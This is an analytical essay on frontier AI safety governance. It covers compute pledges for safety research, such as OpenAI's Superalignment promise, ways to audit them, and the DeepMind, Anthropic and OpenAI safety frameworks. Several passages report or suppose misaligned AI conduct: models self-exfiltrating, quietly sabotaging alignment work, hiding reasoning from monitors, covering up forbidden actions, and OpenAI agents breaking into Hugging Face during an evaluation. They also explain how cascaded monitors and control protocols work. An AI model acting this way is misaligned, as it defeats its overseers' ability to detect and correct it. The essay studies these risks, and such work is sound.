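Theft is the case that favours security most. A limit on compute does little here, because running a stolen model takes so few chips. The 400-billion-parameter model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it produces, or 8 × 10^11. An H100 working at a tenth of its full speed could produce

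10^14 ÷ (8 × 10^11) = 125 tokens a second

A thousand smuggled H100s, worth about $23.5 million at the price from the previous section, could then run 2,500 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each. Security is the right tool, but nobody has shown that it works against a state that prioritizes the theft.

Protecting weights does not stop a rival from training a comparable model, which limits the value of preventing theft. If Chinese developers are only several months behind, perfect security would keep a new capability from them for only about that long. Developers can also protect their research methods, which makes catching up more expensive, but methods are much harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) notes that a short conversation can be enough to pass one on. It recommends dividing knowledge among employees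 so that few know the whole, and at the highest levels restricting travel, remote work and communication. Such restrictions would probably slow research too. A limit on compute directly restricts a rival's ability to train its own model, whether through a cap on everyone or export controls on one country, although it becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

Distillation requires only a model's answers, so securing the weights doesn't prevent it. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of distilling its models on a large scale through fraudulent accounts. It wants Congress to make clear that this is illegal, and American companies to share information about such attacks with each other and the government. In 2024, Anthropic had removed protection against distillation from its lowest security standard, arguing that the models under that standard were not yet dangerous. Monitoring can make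 distillation slower and more expensive, but a company that sells access to its model can't completely stop a persistent buyer from collecting its answers. It could sell only to trusted partners, as Anthropic did at first with Claude Mythos Preview, but it would lose most of its customers.

Anthropic expects tighter chip controls to help here too, because distillation still takes a minimum amount of compute. That may be true for a large "student" model, but Qwen3-8B, a small model, took less compute to train than any of the legal thresholds, so a cap set at one of them would still allow it.

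Once a developer publishes a model's weights, RAND sees no value in securing any particular copy. A compute limit can't recall the copies either, and can help only by preventing the training run. Published weights also make protecting other models less useful, because a criminal group has no reason to steal a well-guarded model if it can download one nearly as good. Google's framework allows for this by permitting weaker security when comparable models are already public. It also lets Google publish a dangerous model's weights if Google judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Anthropic notes that Chinese laboratories have often published capable models, though they now seem to be keeping their best ones private. American security rules would not bind these laboratories.

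A misaligned model differs from all of these because the danger starts inside the company. Google says its security measures also protect against a model copying itself outside the company, though it admits that RAND did not design its security levels for this. Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. This would help, but a model that does AI research needs access to code and experiments, and perhaps to the training of its successor. It could do serious damage with that access even if no weights left the company. A compute cap could prevent the developer from building such a model, but only if someone set it low enough beforehand. Without a cap, the developer has to rely on alignment and control techniques, including tests that the model may be able to recognise.

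## Compute set aside for safety research

Alignment and control research also needs chips, partly because some failures may appear only in the largest models. A safety budget gives a developer's own researchers more compute, whereas export controls and weight security keep chips and model weights from rivals. OpenAI made the best-known promise of such a budget in July 2023 and disbanded the team at the centre of it ten months later.

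### The Superalignment pledge

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, announced that they would lead a new team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever and Leike did not expect existing alignment methods to work on a superintelligence, because those methods depend on people judging what a model does. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date", which Leike said was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

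The team wanted to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute to solve the rest of the problem. To be able to trust the system, they first planned to have AI help people judge work too hard to judge unaided, and to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in the model's internals. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check whether their tests detected the misalignment.

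*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team who said it never got close to 20 percent. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers request extra chips in between, but the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The team still published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

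Most of the sources said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and Altman returned within days. Sutskever stopped working at the company, and the team lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its chips. One source, though, said the problems had existed from the start.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members into other research groups. Fortune (2024) names eight more safety researchers who had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have been angry with their employer. But Leike said much the same under his own name, so the refusals seem well established.

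OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike publicly and said safety work should focus more on rigorously testing models under development and less on theorising about future ones. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm instead of keeping them isolated. Working beside the people who build the models could well make safety researchers more effective, but the move also removed the only budget that anyone could have compared with the pledge.

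That summer a group of senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its 20 percent promise and, if not, what share of its compute went to safety. Senator Schatz's office published their letter. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep the promise over several years, as NDTV reports. He added that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, but gave no figure for the compute used so far.

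The 2023 announcement partly supports him, since it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and described safety work on products such as ChatGPT as additional to that effort. The promise is much easier to keep if all safety work counts toward it.

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet its commitment by providing most of the compute at the end. There is a technical case for waiting, because the plan needed vast amounts of compute only once the automated researcher existed. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI refused the much smaller early requests. Also, by 2027 a fifth of its 2023 compute would be a very small share of what it owned.

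### What the 20 percent is a share of

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute in the first year, and its total triples every year. That was roughly how fast investment in the largest training runs was growing, according to Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. After three years the total is 2,700 units, and a fixed 20 units is only

20 ÷ 2,700 ≈ 0.7%

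of it. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or very little until the fourth year. The table compares some readings of the promise.

| Reading of "20 percent" | Units in year 1 | Units in year 4 | Four-year total | Share of all compute used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of each year's use | 20 | 540 | 800 | 20% |
| A fifth of the original chips, kept for four years | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
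| A fifth of the first year's use, spread over four years | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |

The first reading gives safety researchers forty times as much compute as the last. OpenAI's wording, "secured to date", rules out the first reading unless the company already had contracts for all of its future chips, though it may have had contracts for some. If the developer in the example had already ordered enough chips to reach 900 units, a fifth would be 180 units.

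Setting aside compute for safety research does not slow the developer much under any of these readings. Even under the most generous one, the compute left for everything else grows from 80 units to 2,160.

Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, which would make safety funding comparable to capabilities funding. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. The amount set aside would grow with the budget, so the proposal avoids the main weakness of OpenAI's pledge.

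Setting aside a third of the research budget does not guarantee safety researchers any chips, though. A developer that spends $9 billion a year on research, including $6 billion on compute, could spend the entire $3 billion safety share on salaries. That might be reasonable, since Bengio and colleagues say that simply training bigger models with more compute will not solve these safety problems. The third they call for also covers much more than alignment, including work on bias and on defending society against AI-enabled attacks.

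Research budgets exclude compute used to serve customers, so the percentages are hard to compare. If a developer uses 40 of its 100 units for customers and 60 for research, a third of the research compute is 20 units, or a fifth of the total.

A more recent proposal ties the share to what models can do. ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, asks developers to give safety a quarter of their compute by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and more after that. The quarter comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. By ptd's own rough rule that every 5 points doubles the danger, developers would not have to reach the full quarter until models were

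2^((205 − 169) ÷ 5) ≈ 150

times as dangerous as Astra. The rule is very crude, as ptd admits, but it suggests that 205 is late to start. The post defends the number as something companies might actually accept.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

Anthropic published an estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research driven by AI took about 12 percent. Anthropic did not promise a minimum share for safety, though it discussed reserving compute as one possible use of such figures. It also published its methods so that other developers could report the same figures.

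If the one-third share that Bengio and colleagues proposed applied to compute, Anthropic would need to give safety research more than five times the 6 percent it reports. That comparison is a little unfair. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, relays Anthropic's point that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share does not measure its total effort. A company could have a third of its researchers working on safety and still report using 6 percent of its compute for it.

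But safety researchers also use little compute when their managers refuse to give them more. To tell whether this had happened, an outsider would need to know how much compute the safety teams requested and how much they got. These records would be easier to check than a percentage, and they would have revealed the Superalignment problem within a quarter or two.

In August 2026, OpenAI said new safety monitoring had added about 20 percent to its compute costs, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This is a substantial expense, and OpenAI also paused some frontier training. The figure is easy to confuse with OpenAI's old pledge, but the monitoring applies AI control to existing systems and provides no compute for studying how to align a superintelligence. OpenAI could perhaps still count the monitoring under the broader wording of its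 2024 letter.

### Making a pledge checkable

Outsiders can check a pledge of compute for safety research only if the developer defines safety research, publishes the total compute from which the share is taken, and lets an outsider inspect its records. OpenAI did none of these in its 2023 announcement. Outsiders can estimate the total only roughly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. But OpenAI pledged a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, and an estimate of the total does not show how a company divides its chips between projects.

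*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a fuller system for verifying limits on capability research. The system would also work for a safety budget. The developer logs every job's owner, chip type and chip-hours, and converts hours on different chips into a common unit. AI systems and people then sort the jobs into categories. The developer publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them against the logs.

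Their invented example shows why the published total matters. The developer spends 64 percent of its compute on capability research, 4 percent on other research and 4 percent on automated checks for misuse. The rest serves customers or sits idle. If all the other research is about safety, the developer could report that safety gets 4 percent of its compute, or

4 ÷ (64 + 4) ≈ 6%

of its research compute. With the misuse checks included, it could report 8 percent of all compute. All three figures would be true.

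Dean and Larsen would also have the developer describe perhaps 30 projects that it classified as non-capability work, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute really went to capability research, and readers could recognise it, the chance of catching at least one case would be

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

If only 2 percent were mislabelled, the chance would fall to 45 percent. Random sampling therefore works well against large-scale cheating, but it cannot detect jobs that a developer runs on someone else's chips and leaves out of the logs.

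They concede that a developer determined to cheat could defeat the basic system. They think further measures would bring the error to about 6 percent. That may be accurate enough to check whether capability research has fallen from two-thirds of compute to a fifth. But if they mean 6 percent of all compute, the error is larger than the 4 percent used for safety research in the example, and an auditor could not be sure that the developer did any. Auditing a small safety budget therefore takes much more precision than checking a large cut in capability research.

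Penalties for false disclosures would help, and Dean and Larsen suggest putting the disclosures into the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and later into financial reports, where false statements carry real liability. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor its figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

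An auditor with good access may still be unable to publish much of its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The share of compute set aside for safety research reveals less about research methods, so Anthropic would have less reason to redact it. The public would still need to trust METR's judgement about individual projects.

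### Research that improves both safety and capability

Much alignment research also makes models more useful, because a model that understands what people want is a better product. OpenAI's automated alignment researcher is an extreme case, because an AI system that could do alignment research as well as a person could probably do a lot of other AI research too. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also helps safety. Under their rule, most of the Superalignment team's central project would probably not have counted toward a safety budget.

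Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count doubtful work as capability research, even if that misclassifies some harmless work, because they want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to get around it. They consider jobs that use very little compute too small to matter. The same strictness suits a safety pledge, because otherwise a developer could meet the pledge by renaming projects it would have run anyway.

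However, strict counting pushes developers toward safety research that has no commercial value, which may not be the research that helps most.

Altman and Brockman wrote in 2024 that they wanted "harmony of safety and capabilities". Someone who accepts that view could reasonably count nearly all work on making models reliable as safety research. Suppose that 10 of the 64 units of capability research in Dean and Larsen's example also improve safety. Safety then gets 6 percent of research compute under the strict rule and

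(4 + 10) ÷ 68 ≈ 21%

under the generous one. A developer could avoid some of this dispute by reporting the mixed work separately. In this case it would publish 6 percent for safety alone, 15 percent for work that serves both and 79 percent for capability alone, and the auditor would only have to check that the middle category was honest.

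## Developers' technical safety agendas and what they leave out

Extra compute for safety research helps only if researchers know how to use it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) is one of the more detailed plans for that research. It describes how the company hopes to keep advanced AI from causing "severe harm", meaning harm on the scale of humanity. The plan covers systems at least as good as the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues call it a research agenda because many of the problems in it are unsolved.

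### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

Shah and colleagues group risks by what drives them. Misuse is when a user tells an AI system to do something harmful, such as help attack a power grid. Misalignment is when the system knowingly causes harm its developer didn't intend, for example by giving confident answers that it knows are wrong but that its overseers can't fault. A mistake is when the system causes harm without realising it. For example, a system running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions between many people, companies and AI systems, where fixing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

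Shah and colleagues' agenda covers misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering already makes catastrophic human accidents very unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well on AI. They leave out structural risks because these often require new norms or institutions, which a developer can't create alone.

Their approach to misuse is to test each model for dangerous capabilities and, if they find any, to restrict who can use the model, monitor its users and guard its weights. A team of testers then tries to get around these safeguards. Real attackers may try much harder than the testers, so the testers get advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences.

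Misalignment is harder, because people have to judge work they may not understand. Google DeepMind first tries to train an aligned model using "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge. For instance, two copies of a model might show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. If one copy hides a subtle error, the other gains by exposing it. The company would train the model on these judgements and look for unusual situations in which it might still misbehave.

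If this fails, the company falls back on AI control and treats the model like an employee it doesn't trust. To keep monitoring affordable, a cheap monitor checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a better one. Suppose the cheap check costs 1 percent as much as the work it checks, and the thorough check costs twice as much as the work (both figures are invented). Checking everything thoroughly would add 200 percent to the bill. Sending only 5 percent of cases to the thorough check would add

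1% + 5% × 200% = 11%

Control cannot fully replace alignment in this plan. Shah and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to do the vast majority of the intellectual work of AI safety, with each generation helping to align the next. An aligned model would do its best at this work, but a misaligned model under good control might do it poorly or quietly sabotage it, even if it did no serious harm. People would struggle to notice because the research is new. So if alignment training fails, control makes today's models safer but doesn't give the developer a way to align their successors.

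### Compute as an input to forecasts

The agenda makes five assumptions about how AI will develop. Developers will keep using today's basic approach, which turns more compute and data into better models. AI will keep improving after it matches human abilities. Nobody knows when very capable systems will arrive, but it could be by 2030. AI may speed up AI research, which would make AI improve faster. Finally, general capabilities will improve fairly smoothly as developers add compute, data and research effort.

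Compute comes in mostly as evidence that today's approach will keep working. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the largest training runs have used about four times as much compute each year, while better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given result every eight months. Together these multiply effective compute by

4 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 11.3

a year. They also cite a study that found a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP technically feasible by 2030, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. As possible obstacles they consider electricity, chips, data, the minimum time a network needs to process each batch of data, and whether companies will pay. They don't discuss a legal limit among these obstacles. Compute is something they predict, so that they can have safeguards ready in time.

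Much of the plan depends on smooth progress. If capabilities don't jump far between one scale and the next, researchers can test their methods on today's models, fix what fails and leave the dangers of superintelligence for later. Shah and colleagues can accept sudden improvements only if they are not too large or frequent and are confined to narrow skills. They cite research in which average scores across many tasks stayed predictable to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in compute. Scores on single tasks are more erratic, but they found only a few cases where one rose from chance to above 90 percent in one step. This is decent evidence against a sudden leap across all tasks at once, but it is less reassuring about any particular danger, since 20 points could be the difference between a model that usually fails at something and one that often succeeds.

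Progress can also be smooth relative to compute and still be very fast in calendar time. At 11.3 times a year, effective compute takes

ln 10 ÷ ln 11.3 ≈ 0.95 years

to grow tenfold. If automated research packed ten years of this growth into one, the same step would take about five weeks, and safety researchers would have five weeks for work that used to get a year. Shah and colleagues accept this possibility and hope that AI will speed up safety research by about as much.

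They also consider whether progress could accelerate without any more chips. In the economic model they use, the efficiency of AI software, A, grows at a rate proportional to

A^(−β) × I^λ

where I is research effort, λ is how much extra effort helps and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort rises in step with A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress then speeds up if λ ÷ β is above 1 and slows down if it is below. The best data come from computer chess, where the estimate is 0.83. With β set to 1, each doubling of efficiency would take 2^0.17, or about 1.13, times as long as the one before. A ratio of 1.2 would instead make each doubling about 13 percent quicker than the last. Median estimates for other kinds of software are above 1, but the data are too thin to be sure. The model also ignores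 the compute that researchers need for experiments, which makes it too favourable to acceleration. Shah and colleagues reasonably conclude only that developers should be prepared for it.

### How well the techniques work in 2026

In 2025, Shah and colleagues thought that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, could not yet reveal whether a well-behaved model was secretly misaligned. Developers have since lowered their ambitions for it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers turned from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to problems they can solve directly. Similarly, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within about 18 months.

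One of Lindsey's reasons is that models' written reasoning is becoming a worse guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens both of Google DeepMind's lines of defence, because overseers can use written reasoning to judge a model during training and monitors can use it after it. Anthropic's team is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity instead.

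Models have also done damage. Lindsey mentions attacks on real people's computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concedes that the company had focused its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring. A company can close gaps in coverage if it is willing to pay for it, but reasoning that a model never writes down is a harder problem.

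Developers now say openly that alignment may not work. Google's June 2026 plan for protecting itself from its own AI agents acknowledges that the alignment problem may never be fully solved, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers at Anthropic were more pessimistic in 2025. They thought it unlikely that anyone would understand alignment well enough in time, and "even less likely that we'll know we've succeeded". Developers will therefore probably have to make many decisions on inadequate evidence.

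### What happens when the evidence is inadequate

Google DeepMind wants developers to make a "safety case" for each system, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. The simplest argument is that a model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. In 2025, Shah and colleagues thought this argument held for current models but might soon fail. A developer could instead argue that supervision would catch the model, that training gave it the right aims, or that people understand it well enough to certify it. Shah and colleagues considered that kind of understanding a long way off.

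The simplest argument is already failing for some kinds of misuse. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that their risk was low, though it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. In August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached "Critical" capability in cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

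| Plan | If the safety evidence is inadequate | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda of Shah and colleagues | Strengthen the safeguards and test again | Google, under its separate safety framework |
| Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic | Delay in two specified cases; otherwise weigh the risks against the benefits | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust |
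| Preparedness Framework of OpenAI | Add safeguards before release; at "Critical", halt development until OpenAI has specified them | The chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule |

None of these plans binds another developer.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, was the strictest. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

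That version used compute to schedule the tests. Anthropic would test a model whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months to allow for improvements after pre-training. The tests were meant to raise the alarm while the model was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level. A model that only just passed one test would then have reached at most

4 ÷ 6 ≈ 67%

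of the effective compute at which it became dangerous by the time of the next. In 2024, Anthropic extended the three months to six, because testing so often left its teams too little time to do it well. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise number. At the growth rate in Google DeepMind's agenda, a fourfold increase takes about seven months, so the six-month rule would usually have come first. The compute rule would have mattered most if progress accelerated, since it would automatically have brought the tests closer together.

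The 2026 policy keeps effective compute as a measure of whether AI has taken over AI research. Anthropic will conclude that it has if models could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. If compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for 81-fold growth (9^2). In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. AI could therefore do most of the research without meeting the second condition, as long as other sources of progress slowed enough to cancel out the gain.

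Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026. It argued that if careful developers stopped and others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It now promises to delay only when it is clearly ahead or when all its competitors have strong safeguards. If it is delaying because it is ahead, the delay lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing, and if it doesn't pause, it must publish its reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks. If those reasons depend heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve. This is a real check, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance. Outside reviewers can publish criticism but can't block anything, and the policy requires them only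 for a model that passes the automation test, and only if Anthropic withholds important parts of its risk report from the public.

The personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the policy of the same name was less of a break than it looked, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. On that reading, the old promise was never as firm as many people thought.

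Anthropic sometimes holds models back. In November 2026, it delayed its next model by six weeks to work on safeguards, and Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors apparently did not see the delay as very costly. A long delay while rivals released better models would be a harder test of Anthropic's willingness to hold back.

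**OpenAI.** In 2025, OpenAI also made its commitments depend more on what rivals do. It had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, but under the new framework it might release even a "critical" one if a rival already had, according to Fortune (2025). The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objects that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that its safeguards work, which makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI has kept its commitments.

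In August 2026, the company was more cautious in practice. After the Hugging Face break-in and the early results on Astra, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it looked for better evidence of alignment in smaller ones. It now relies on monitoring, alignment and security together, and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. This is a good response to inadequate evidence, and probably better than the written framework, which OpenAI says it will revise. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop and what evidence would be enough to resume.

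The head of a safety research group at Anthropic set out a more ambitious personal plan in 2024. A developer would keep up with the frontier, make its early human-level systems reliably harmless, and then have them do most of the remaining alignment research. Outside institutions would make the biggest decisions about superhuman AI. Critics replied that nobody had checked whether those institutions would be capable of making them. The plan is most vulnerable when the research is handed over. If the developer can't tell by then whether the AI systems doing the research are aligned, it would have to rely on their work to find out. Like the company frameworks, the plan gives nobody the power to stop a rival that hands over its research too early.

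California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but the developers write those frameworks and can change them. The law may also not cover their most ambitious promises. OpenAI (2026) explains its legal compliance in a separate document and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current requirements. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

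### Why the plans leave out limits on other developers

Authors may leave something out because they think it is unnecessary, because it is outside their expertise, or because they expect governments to deal with it, so an omission doesn't always mean they rejected it.

Google DeepMind's agenda leaves out governance because it covers technical work at one company. Shah and colleagues call governance questions that need wider engagement "out of scope", but also describe governance as "equally if not more important" than the technical work. They warn that if one careless developer races ahead, restraint by the others may achieve little. So their silence about a legal limit on compute is not evidence that they oppose one. The 2024 plan from Anthropic's research leader also concentrates on technical research, which its author attributes to their role and background.

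Anthropic's early policy depended on governments. The company expected some later safeguards to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and hoped that by then the world would see the dangers and governments would help coordinate a response. By February 2026, Anthropic had concluded that government action was slow and that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. It still wants outside bodies to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. But when governments didn't take on the role it had hoped for, Anthropic weakened its own promise. It is now trying to do some of that work itself, with a policy proposal on the pace of AI development due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). OpenAI's August statement also covers only its own research,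 and the company has been asking governments to handle international coordination since 2023.

Some omissions reflect a judgement that a measure is unnecessary. Google DeepMind defers the question of superintelligence because it expects smooth progress to give enough warning, which is risky if that warning could shrink to a few weeks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He is arguing against a halt, so this doesn't show what he thinks of a looser limit on compute. His promise to stop also depends on Anthropic being able to recognise that alignment has failed, which its own researchers doubted in 2025. Even if Anthropic stopped, its competitors could carry on.

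## Researchers' plans for the early arrival of powerful AI

Some researchers outside the large developers have asked what anyone could still do if AI able to replace human researchers arrived within a few years. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) wrote a plan for a hypothetical developer that expected to build AGI by 2027, was ready to follow his advice, and would accept a delay of no more than three months. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He thought the 2024 plan from Anthropic's research leader was insufficient for the stakes. He also thought his own was far from sufficient, and published it mainly to prompt better ones.

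### Hobbhahn's minimum

In January 2025, Hobbhahn's median forecast was that AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027, and that companies would have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers by 2028. He assumed no breakthrough in alignment and very little political will, with no major treaty, no large new laws in the US or Britain, and no company willing to stop racing.

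Under these conditions, he thought two things were necessary. First, by the time AI can replace a top researcher, the developer must protect its weights and research secrets to at least SL4, RAND's standard for stopping the ordinary operations of leading state agencies. Second, the first model that greatly speeds up research must not be "scheming" (secretly working against its developer) in a way the developer can neither detect nor stop. The developer would then keep this model away from the public, have it do perhaps a hundred years' worth of safety research in less than a year, and use the results to make the next model safe enough to trust with more.

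To get that far, developers would keep their models' written reasoning readable and honest, even if this made ordinary use twice as expensive and high-stakes use up to five times as expensive. They would rely mainly on monitoring that reasoning, with AI control as a second line of defence. If people could no longer read the reasoning, control would have to become the main defence. Hobbhahn also considers security, better tests and a much deeper understanding of scheming essential. He gives interpretability and other fundamental research a lower priority, because two or three years is too short to count on their success.

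The plan contains no limit on compute. Hobbhahn mentions an argument that a shortage of hardware might slow recursive self-improvement, but he thinks better software alone could drive it. His other points about compute concern only its use within the company. He would stop employees from running large, unmonitored fine-tuning jobs on the company's models. He also suggests that once AI does most of the work, a company might reasonably dismiss its least trustworthy staff and give the rest more compute.

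Nearly two years later, neither minimum looks assured. Anthropic's current protections probably fall short of RAND's SL3, and the newest models' written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Hobbhahn allowed for the second problem by keeping control measures ready as a backup, but the plan now depends on them.

One reader objected that the plan leaves out governments, which might react suddenly, and said that helping them react well deserves its own plan. Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see someone write one. Another liked the measures but doubted that leaving out any one of them would very likely lead to catastrophe. Hobbhahn conceded this and said he meant that the risk would be clearly higher than humanity should accept. A third pointed out that the plan ends with the first trustworthy AI and doesn't cover what happens when somebody steals or reproduces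 it. This gap is large but deliberate, because Hobbhahn had limited the post to reaching the first trustworthy AI without irreversible harm.

He also argued that people who expect AGI later should still give his timeline at least a 10 percent chance, and that this is enough to need a plan. It doesn't settle how much effort the early case deserves. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, proposes multiplying the probability of each case by how much good the effort would do in it. If early arrival has a 20 percent chance (an invented figure), effort would have to achieve more than

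0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4

times as much in the early case to be better spent there. That could be true, because few people have prepared for it, but short deadlines also leave less time for anything to work.

### Using AI to make AI safe

Hobbhahn's plan and most of the others depend on having AI do safety research. *AI for AI safety* (Joe Carlsmith, 2025) gives the general argument. More capable AI speeds up the building of still more capable AI, but it can also speed up the work of making AI safe, and the outcome depends on which process runs faster. Carlsmith wants to direct as much AI labour as possible into safety work, using it to develop new capabilities safely, forecast and track how dangerous they are, and hold development back when it is too dangerous.

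Carlsmith's essay is a framework with no timetable or fixed list of steps. Limiting compute could be one way to hold development back, but his argument doesn't depend on it. AI might help just as much by making an agreement easier to negotiate or check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he looked more closely at using AI for alignment research. Carlsmith was then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and moved to Anthropic in November 2025.

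One objection is that today's methods may never automate really sophisticated thinking, and that whatever replaced them might break the assumptions behind the analysis. Carlsmith called this a fair point. The objection has lost some force as developers have given more of their research to models. But a model can be good at running experiments and still be poor at judging whether an alignment argument is sound.

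Josh Clymer, a safety researcher at Redwood Research according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, turned the idea into advice for an imaginary responsible developer called Magma. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (Clymer, 2025) recommends that Magma scale up its models aggressively until AI noticeably speeds up AI development. Until then, Magma would focus most of its safety effort on preparation rather than on the risks of its current models. It would raise awareness of the dangers, get ready to have its models do safety research, and build extreme security.

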